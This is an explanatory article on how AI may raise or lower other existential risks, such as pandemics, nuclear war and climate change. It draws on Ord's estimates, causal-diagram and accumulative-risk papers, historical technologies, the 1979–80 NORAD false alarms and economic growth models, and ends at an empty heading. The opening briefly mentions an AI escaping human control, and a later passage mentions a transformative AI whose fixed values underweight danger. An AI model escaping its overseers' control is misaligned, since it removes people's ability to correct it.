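# How advanced AI raises or lowers the other existential risks

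## The other existential risks and the ways AI can change them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Researchers study possible causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Many now include artificial intelligence (AI), because a system more capable than people might escape human control. AI can also make the other catastrophes more or less likely, even if it never becomes dangerous in its own right, because biologists, armed forces, climate scientists and astronomers all use it. Nobody has established how large these indirect effects are, or whether they raise or lower the overall risk.

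### Basic terms

A catastrophe that people survive can still be existential if its damage is permanent. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a collapse ruins the environment so badly that humanity lives by foraging forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can ever remove it. A disaster that killed half of humanity but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period, usually a century.

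A risk factor raises the probability of existential catastrophes without being one itself. Ord's standard example is war between great powers. He told Fitch that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps a tenth of the century's existential risk. A security factor lowers the probability of several kinds of existential catastrophe.

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. A light bulb's daily hazard rate is the chance that it burns out today, given that it still worked this morning. A constant hazard rate *h* per year gives a risk of 1 − (1 − *h*)^100 over a century, so 0.2% a year adds up to about 18%.

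A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear arsenals. A family living on a flood plain faces this kind of risk, which adds up with every year they stay. A transition risk arises once, during a change from one condition to another, as in a surgical operation. The family should move quickly, but a surgeon should take care even if the operation takes longer. AI complicates this because its arrival is a transition risk, and it may also shorten or lengthen the time the world is exposed to other dangers.

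### Ord's estimates and his revisions

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the existential risk from each major source over the next hundred years. The figures below follow Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates. The last column shows which way Ord thought the risk had moved for the four estimates he revisited in 2024.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | Ord's view of the change (2024) |
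|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed (pandemics as a whole) |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed (pandemics as a whole) |
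| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 | – |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | – |

These are one philosopher's judgements. Ord warned readers not to take them as objective or precise, and meant them to show the right order of magnitude. Other informed people would rank the risks differently. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), a researcher's commentary on the headline figure, treats climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as the big issues, and rogue AI and large asteroids as less concerning.

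The numbers are still useful as starting values because the gaps between them are so wide. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war. If AI halved the risk from engineered pandemics, total risk would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points if it halved the risk from nuclear war. Great-power war, at a tenth of the total, also accounts for about 1.7 points, several times the direct risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together. On Ord's figures, AI's influence on relations between powerful states could matter more than its influence on any one of those three.

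In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. Climate risk was lower partly because emissions were no longer following the worst of the four standard scenarios and were heading between the two mildest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme cases less plausible. Nuclear risk was higher because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was two years from expiry, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. Ord did not give new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought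 none had changed by that much.

He does not cite AI as a reason for changing the climate and nuclear estimates. Among the risks other than AI itself, he mentions AI only when discussing pandemics.

He also distinguishes between lower emissions, which reduced the danger from climate change, and the narrower range of estimated warming, which only gave people evidence that the danger had been smaller all along. Similarly, an AI system that improves a forecast gives people better evidence about a risk, but it changes the risk itself only if somebody acts on the forecast.

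### Four points at which AI can act

Ord arrived at his nuclear figure by multiplying two guesses: a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the century, and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The product is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. A finer division of the same kind separates four places where AI could make a difference:

*P* = *F* × *S* × *R* × *C*

Here *F* is the probability that the triggering event happens, *S* the probability that it then spreads across the world, *R* the probability that people's response fails to prevent a collapse, and *C* the probability that civilization never recovers. AI can raise or lower each probability, as in the case of engineered pandemics.

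AI can change the likelihood of the triggering event, the release of a catastrophic pathogen. Ord argues that very few people want to release one, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. Language models enlarge this group by making the skills easier to learn. He sees this as speeding up an existing trend, since new biotechnology techniques already spread quickly to people with less training and simpler laboratories. AI could also make attacks less frequent by helping companies that make DNA to order recognize a customer who is assembling a dangerous sequence from disguised pieces.

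Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, raise the possibility that AI will help malicious groups design and produce dangerous pathogens. They call the idea speculative, but support it by pointing to AI's success in predicting how proteins fold. Such a group could select for easy transmission, so that the pathogen would spread further once released. AI might also lower the risk by helping to detect new pathogens early. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Applied to waste water or airport air, it could expose a new pathogen before anyone fell ill, because the unknown sequence would become exponentially more common from one sample to the next. Ord describes this technique without crediting AI, but machine learning is well suited to searching large volumes of noisy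 sequence data.

The response to a pandemic depends on medicine and public cooperation, and AI affects both. Laboratories had several Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two, and AI tools for molecular biology might speed up the development of future vaccines. DeepMind's AlphaFold system has increased the number of known protein structures from about 50 thousand to 200 million. But a vaccine helps little if people refuse it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that social media recommendation algorithms helped spread falsehoods about Covid-19, and that these falsehoods erode the trust that quarantines, masks and mass vaccination all rely on. Ord thinks the pandemic showed that unity against a common threat lasts a few months before politics divides people again.

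Recovery is the hardest term to observe. AI systems that store and explain technical knowledge might help a small surviving population restart farming, medicine and industry. But a society that had left its power grids and food distribution to AI could have no one who knows how to run them by hand.

Because the terms multiply, smaller changes in several terms can cancel a large change in one. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI doubled the chance of an engineered outbreak and cut each of the other three terms by a fifth. The overall risk would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.02 times what it was before. Even a very solid finding about one term therefore leaves the net effect open. The terms also move together in practice. Rivalry between states could encourage the development of biological weapons and also weaken the international cooperation needed in an outbreak.

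### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal diagram

The fullest early account of such connections is Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper, presented at a conference on AI and ethics in August 2022. They hypothesize that already documented effects of AI can act as existential risk factors, even without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across the board. They consider only AI that already existed or had a clear path to deployment. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, that meant mainly recommendation algorithms, facial recognition and machine learning in cybersecurity.

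The diagram runs from AI on the left, through its effects on society, to sources of existential risk on the right. A box in the middle holds general risk factors, such as compromised political decision-making and the diversion of resources from other dangers. Colours mark seven kinds of causal link.

| Causal link | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; diversion of resources |
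| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Deliberate misuse | AI directly | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Emissions from training AI | AI directly | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Risk of a stable repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and corporations | Political decision-making |
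| Changed collective behaviour | Social media | Political decision-making; biological and environmental risk |

AI's most consequential effects on other existential risks come through state power. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe American alarm at China's ambitions in AI and suggest that this alarm could be dangerous even if mistaken, because believing there is a race is enough to start one. A race would discourage cooperation and safety precautions, and between nuclear powers it could raise the chance of a first strike. AI may also shift the balance between cyberattackers and defenders, but in their diagram this affects existential risk only by straining relations between states. Within states, AI surveillance makes lasting repressive autocracy more feasible, and such an autocracy would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

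The paper argues that companies can gain enough leverage over governments to weaken regulation and other political decisions on which protection against many dangers depends. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in the year to April 2021, which would have placed it 54th among countries ranked by gross domestic product. When Australia proposed in February 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

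AI can affect other existential risks by changing the information people see. Platforms funded by advertising earn more when users stay longer, so their algorithms favour emotionally charged material, and the resulting polarization makes it harder for legislatures to agree. Synthetic media also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. These effects matter most for dangers where public behaviour changes the outcome, and the paper names pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

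Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judge tension between states especially important for research because, in their diagram, it bears on five of their six sources of risk, while surveillance bears on only one. They rightly call deductions of this kind "speculative at best", since the number of arrows doesn't show how strong each link is. The arrow from training emissions to environmental risk looks the same as the one from great-power war to nuclear risk. Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk gives some support to their focus on tension between states, but it is also a judgement.

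The diagram also deliberately includes only harmful links. The paper states that AI could help significantly against existential risks, but it says little about these benefits because it does not aim to weigh them against the harms. For natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, it identifies no particular harm from AI beyond the general factors, and it briefly notes that AI may be useful there. The paper makes a good case that the harmful paths exist, but it cannot support a conclusion about the net effect and does not offer one.

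### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more general account of how modest harms could end in an existential catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, that AI threatens humanity through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Kasirzadeh cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen among a growing number of researchers who do not necessarily hold the decisive view.

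She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how interacting parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. A small disturbance spreads from one place through connections, grows as failures feed on one another, and pushes the system past a threshold. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which several problems make one another harder to handle. Fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

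Her distinction matters for the other existential risks because the trigger need not come from AI. A resilient world might recover from a severe pandemic or a limited nuclear war, but the same event might be an existential catastrophe in a world that AI had made brittle. In the product above, decisive risk is a separate danger with its own triggering event, whereas accumulative risk raises *R* and *C* for many dangers at once.

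A thought experiment can show that such a path is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh draws a graph in which society partly recovers from individual shocks while its overall fragility keeps increasing, but she presents it as a qualitative sketch, not a prediction. It is an open question whether fragility really increases, because improvements could accumulate too. Better disease surveillance, more reliable grids and faster vaccine production would each make the next shock easier to absorb.

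### Why no single kind of evidence settles the matter

Researchers can't measure how AI changes an existential risk in the usual way, by comparing accident counts with and without the technology. Humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, and nobody would be in a position to learn from one. Ord explained to Fitch that measuring a 1% chance might take a thousand trials, of which about ten would end badly. For existential risks, researchers have to rely on what he calls evidential probabilities, which they reach by reasoning from the best evidence available instead of from measured frequencies.

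Humanity's survival so far is evidence that the risk of natural extinction is low. In a 2019 calculation included in Aird's database, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to argue that the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and capable AI for far less time, so we can infer very little about the risk from either in this way.

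We have no second Earth without AI to compare with ours. AI improved rapidly between 2019 and 2024, but those years also included Covid-19 and the invasion of Ukraine. Even if someone could measure total existential risk in both 2019 and 2024, they could not tell from the difference how much of the change came from AI.

Researchers can study parts of the problem. The historical record shows how earlier technologies, such as electricity, altered the dangers of their time, though none was quite like AI. Researchers use formal models to calculate how faster technological progress would change total risk under stated assumptions, and philosophers examine whether a superintelligence that serves human ends could permanently reduce the danger. Laboratory trials measure how much AI helps a person with a biological task, which bears on *F* but hardly on *C*. In simulated crises, people or AI models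 make decisions about nuclear weapons without the fear real leaders would feel. Tests of monitoring systems measure how well AI detects a hidden explosion, a changing climate or an approaching asteroid, but not whether governments would respond to the warning. Real outages show how far society already depends on its computers, though on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe. Feasibility studies assess whether refuges or AI-assisted rebuilding could work at all. Only expert estimates cover the whole question, and there is no past existential catastrophe to check them against.

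## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to catastrophic risk

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions wherever people adopt it. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives this definition, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. In a steam-driven factory, belts and shafts carried power from a central engine, so owners had to group the machines around it. Electric motors let them put each machine wherever the work required, and the new layouts raised output much more than cheaper energy alone would have.

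Steam, electricity and computing are the closest precedents for AI's effect on catastrophic risk. Each removed some dangers and created others, and sometimes the same machine did both.

### Steam power

Engineers first used steam engines in the eighteenth century, to pump water out of mines. Steam power spread to factories, railways and ships in the early nineteenth century, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount in *Engines of Power*. Railways and steamships could bring grain to a region whose harvest had failed, and famine eventually became much rarer. An Our World in Data dataset attributes about 128 million deaths to famine between 1860 and 2016, the great majority of them before 1970.

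The older figures in that dataset are estimates from patchy records, and historians' death tolls for a single famine can differ by millions. Steam also explains only part of the decline in famine, alongside fertilizers, medicine, public relief and better government. During the Indian famine of 1876–78, which killed more than five million people, railways carried grain to the ports for export.

The largest long-term danger from steam power was global warming, which its inventors had no reason to expect. Burning fossil fuels released well under 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1800, about 2 billion in 1900 and more than 35 billion a year in the early 2020s. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to more than 420. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius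 did not calculate how much the gas could warm the planet until 1896, and he expected the warming to be beneficial.

Faster transport also carried disease. Cholera travelled by steamship in the nineteenth century, and troop trains and troopships spread the influenza of 1918.

### Electricity

Electricity let people send warnings faster than a storm could travel. Robert FitzRoy, who ran Britain's new weather office, began telegraphing storm warnings to the country's ports in 1861. Electric pumps and refrigeration later made water and food safer.

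Electricity contributed to catastrophic risk mainly by making war between great powers more destructive. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55% by 1919, and electrification made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were building 30,000 a year by the end. American industry built more than 250,000 during the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity increased military power indirectly through industry, as well as directly through its use in communications, searchlights and gunnery. Nuclear weapons also depended on electricity. The Manhattan Project built its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly because the region had enough electric power to run them.

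Contemporaries mostly mispredicted how electricity would change war. Magazines predicted electric death rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine so deadly that it would end war. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who led the effort to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, warships could hardly operate without it. If a specialist could be that wrong about his own field, present-day lists of AI's military uses probably omit some of the most important ones.

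### Computing

ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, ran calculations for both a weapon and a means of protection within five years. Its first large job, in December 1945, was for the hydrogen bomb. In 1950 it produced the first computer weather forecasts.

Early calculations for the hydrogen bomb were too crude to show whether the design would work. Later ones, done by hand and on ENIAC, indicated that it would not, so the physicists looked for a different approach. They found one in 1951 and used several computers to work out the details. The United States tested the new design on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union followed in 1955 with far fewer computers, so electronic computing probably brought thermonuclear weapons forward by some years but was not strictly necessary.

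Weather forecasting improved more slowly. The range of a useful forecast has grown by roughly a day per decade, and the benefit is clearest for storms. The cyclone that struck what is now Bangladesh in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people, while Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 in 2007. Volunteers who carried the warnings from village to village, and shelters, were as necessary as the forecasts.

Deaths from natural disasters have fallen worldwide. EM-DAT, an international disaster database kept at the University of Louvain in Belgium, records about half a million deaths a year in the 1920s and about 50,000 a year in the 2010s, although the world's population more than tripled. These figures have serious limits. Three droughts, two in China and one in the Soviet Union, account for most of the 1920s total, and war and politics contributed to those deaths. The database omits China's famine of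 1959–61, which killed tens of millions and had mainly political causes. It also omits many small disasters in the early decades, which would make the true decline steeper. A fall in ordinary disaster deaths is also weak evidence about extinction risk, because a century is too short to include the largest eruptions and impacts.

Computing has helped with asteroids, a danger that really could be existential. Digital cameras and software that picks out moving points of light allowed astronomers to find more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre by 2011. None of these found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The surveys have so far mostly shown that the danger was smaller than people feared, but they would also give enough warning to attempt a deflection.

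### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Computers also introduced a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake. On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow fed into the live warning displays, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. Another Archive posting gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400.

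The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The test data ran for three minutes, and according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes from when the data first appeared to conclude that no attack was under way. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers cancelled the alert because the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles showed nothing. NORAD could never reproduce the fault.

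The failure of 3 June 1980 was simpler. A NORAD computer routinely sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and some of the zeros turned into twos, so Strategic Air Command received warnings of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines and missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, but the numbers followed no consistent pattern and the sensors again showed nothing. NORAD kept the system running to find the cause, and the error recurred on 6 June. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although it did not fail again when tested. A declassified document from the National Security Archive records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures that month for confirming such warnings before commanders raised readiness or moved forces.

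Accounts differ on how close these incidents came to war. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, told President Carter that more false alerts were possible but that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this too optimistic, because officers might have been more nervous if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that the system was badly designed. *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, an opinion column by Huessy, cites a Senate committee's investigation against the claim that the warnings nearly led to war.

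Both Brown and Sagan have a point. People caught the error every time, but always in peacetime and with independent sensors to consult. Those sensors were products of electronics and computing. Early-warning satellites gave leaders 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a missile attack, compared with about 15 from the radars of the early 1960s. Computing therefore produced both the false alarms and some of the evidence that exposed them, so the incidents can't show whether it made accidental war more or less likely overall.

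### The natural extinction rate

Another approach estimates the extinction risk people would face without modern technology and attributes the rest to technology. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the natural risk.

If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). A high rate would make a long survival very unlikely, so one can set aside rates for which that chance falls below a chosen level. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If its yearly extinction risk had been 1 in 870,000, it would have had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is probably lower. This upper limit depends on the chosen level and on when one starts counting.

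| Survival record used | Ceiling if a 1-in-10 fluke counts as too unlikely | Ceiling if only a 1-in-1,000,000 fluke does |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (older Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

Thus 1 in 870,000 is a likely ceiling, but an optimistic one. It also counts the whole genus as having survived, though *Homo erectus* and several other human species died out. As a check on its ceilings, the paper cites extinction rates for mammals, the highest of which is about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is slightly higher than 1 in 870,000 but far below the near-certain ceiling of 1 in 14,000.

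Survivorship bias could undermine this argument, because only a species that has survived can study its own past, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by supposing that humans must pass some further step, such as language or science, before they can make the calculation. If that step can happen at any time, the bias is small. Under a very high extinction rate, the few survivors would mostly be those who took the step early, so they would look back on a short history. In the simplest model, the near-certain ceiling on the extinction rate rises by a factor of only 1.2. The argument fails if the step always takes about 200,000 years, because then every observer sees a long record whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years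 ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The optimistic ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 8,700 over a century. If Ord's total of 1 in 6 for all existential risks were right, natural extinction would account for less than a tenth of one per cent of it, or at most about 4% under the near-certain ceiling. Nearly all the rest would come from human activity, most of it involving modern technology. But Ord's total is a judgement, and nature's share depends on it. If the total were only 1 in 1,000, nature could account for more than a tenth, even under the optimistic ceiling.

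The paper argues that human-caused risks are probably larger than natural ones, using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as its example. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, far above either ceiling. But 1962 was the most dangerous year of the Cold War. Using Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war per century, and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, the yearly risk is about 1 in 2 million, below the natural ceiling. Survival data can therefore show that natural risk is low, but the claim that technological risk is much higher depends on estimates of what modern weapons could do.

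### What carries over to AI

Past general-purpose technologies brought broad economic, military and political change, but slowly and unevenly. Garfinkel (2023) draws this lesson in *The impact of artificial intelligence* and expects AI to fit the pattern at first. Ding and Dafoe note that electricity took about four decades after the key inventions to have widespread effects in industry, and at least as long in armed forces. If AI follows the same course from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they suggest, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They also expect communications, intelligence and logistics to matter more than autonomous weapons.

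Ding and Dafoe also argue that general-purpose technologies favour countries with a large civilian industry to draw on. Russia's navy had capable submarines in the First World War, but its army lacked the electricians and equipment for modern signalling. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages. They took about 100,000 Russian prisoners. Russia's success with submarines makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, though Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case is limited evidence. If AI works the same way, it could widen the gap between great powers, which matters because war between them is a large risk factor for existential catastrophe.

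The precedents are weak because there are only three and they aren't independent, since steam turbines generate most electricity and computers run on electricity. Garfinkel adds that AI might not belong with them. If it eventually replaced human labour in most fields, the two closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies did. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity raised productivity only after a substantial lag, and that the lag for computing was less marked. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its launch in November 2022. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a factory or an army around one, and reorganization caused much of the delay with electricity.

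Even a long lag would be less reassuring than it sounds, because general benefits need wide adoption, whereas a single laboratory can develop a catastrophic weapon. The hydrogen bomb came only seven years after ENIAC's first calculation for it, but economists were still looking for computers' effect on productivity in the late 1980s, more than forty years after that calculation. Emissions, by contrast, became dangerous only after billions of people had come to depend on fossil fuels.

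Survivorship bias is harder to dismiss here than for natural risk. Trajtenberg (2017) writes in *AI as the next GPT* that "dismal prophecies" about great technological advances rarely come true. He is writing mainly about jobs, where the record is informative because people would survive mass unemployment and could report it. Nobody would be left to record a technology that had caused extinction, so every list of past technologies will show that none did.

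Even without that bias, the record is too short to tell us much about extinction risk. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use rules out only risks above roughly 2.8% a year, above which humanity would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving the period. Smaller disasters and near misses are more useful evidence because people survive to describe them.

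### Frequent harms and rare extreme ones

A common summary of this history, that technology lowers frequent harms and raises rare extreme ones, is only partly right about frequent harms. Technology reduced the harm from famine and storms, though it did so together with wealth, medicine and government. It increased some other frequent harms. Motor vehicles now kill more than a million people a year, and industrial production made the world wars far deadlier than they could otherwise have been.

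The claim that technology has increased rare, extreme dangers is partly right. Before 1945 nobody could have destroyed most of the world's cities in a day, and before industrialization nobody could have changed the climate within two centuries. These dangers are certainly new, but their probability is a matter of judgement. Asteroids are a clear exception, since the danger they pose is as rare and extreme as any and technology has only helped.

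Historically, technology has mostly reduced dangers from nature and added dangers from people's own actions, whether deliberate or accidental. Natural extinction risk was already very low, so even eliminating it would lower total risk very little. On this reading, AI's effect on total risk depends mainly on how it affects weapons, pollution and relations between states.

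## Models of faster technological progress and total risk

Economists use formal models to study what would happen if AI made every technology, protective and dangerous alike, arrive sooner. The history of steam, electricity and computing can't show this. Readers can check whether a model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

The best-known model is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI. They conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. They were arguing against a common view that people who care about the long-term future should want technology to slow down.

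### Why faster progress can mean less risk

The model starts from the hazard rate, *δ*, which can change over time. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and it determines the probability that a catastrophe never happens:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*t*) d*t*

Probability of survival = *e*^(−*X*)

Cumulative risk, *X*, can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A value of 0.2 means an 82% chance of survival, and a value of 2 means 14%. If *X* is infinite, catastrophe is certain. Humanity can therefore have a long future only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep *X* finite. A hazard rate proportional to 1/*t* would fall too slowly, because it would still add up to infinity.

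Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level has its own mixture of dangers and protections, such as the ability to engineer a pathogen and the ability to detect one. If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through every level once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

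Here *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/*Ȧ* is the time spent at each level of technology. Faster progress shortens that time without changing how dangerous the level is. Likewise, a driver who doubles their speed on a road below a crumbling cliff spends half as long under the falling rocks.

Suppose that humanity must pass through ten levels of technology before it reaches safety, each lasting ten years with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. Cumulative risk is 10 × 10 × 0.002 = 0.20, and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts five years, so cumulative risk is 0.10 and the chance of survival is 90%.

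The people who live through the acceleration might still be worse off. Suppose instead that the hazard rate rises steadily from 0.02% a year at the first level to 0.38% at the tenth, which gives the same average. Cumulative risk over the first fifty years is then 0.05 at normal speed and 0.10 at double speed, because at double speed the world also passes through the most dangerous levels in that time. The danger is then over at double speed, while another 0.15 lies ahead at normal speed. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore noted that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

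These figures assume that the world is safe after the tenth level. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.2% forever, catastrophe would be certain at any speed. Stopping at one level would also make catastrophe certain, because a constant hazard rate adds up to infinity over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

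### The Kuznets curve of risk

The simple model gives no reason to expect existential risk to fall eventually, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in economics. Simon Kuznets suggested in the 1950s that inequality first rises and then falls as a country grows richer, and later economists proposed a similar curve for pollution. Existential risk might follow the same path because safety is a luxury. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce. In a rich society, a little more consumption adds less to people's welfare, and they have better lives to lose, so they will give up more for safety.

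In the full model, a planner decides what fraction *x* of potential consumption people actually enjoy. The planner gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *δ̄* is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set *α* above zero, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They set *β* above *α*, so a society can always reduce the danger without becoming poorer, by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety.

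The planner's spending on safety makes long-term survival possible only if *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, while above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics.

Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the peak in 2049 is not a forecast.

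Governments would have to do a great deal to follow the path in the simulation. With these parameters, potential consumption grows by 2% a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8% in the long run, because safety takes an ever larger share. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) cites evidence that rich countries have been moving in this direction, with health taking a growing share of research spending and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules rising sharply since 1970.

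Health care spending is an overly hopeful guide to spending on existential risk, because people who pay for health care mostly protect themselves. A country that pays to prevent an engineered pandemic protects everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the relevant spending, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

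*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions that a lack of coordination could stop the curve from turning down. It also describes a problem specific to transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did). If people fixed such a system's values before anyone realized that rising consumption increases existential risk, the system might underestimate the danger and never pay for protection. The philosopher David Thorstad has a more basic objection. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, an early version of the Kuznets model treated consumption as the source of danger, when new technology is the likelier source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current version avoids this problem.

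### When protection doesn't speed up

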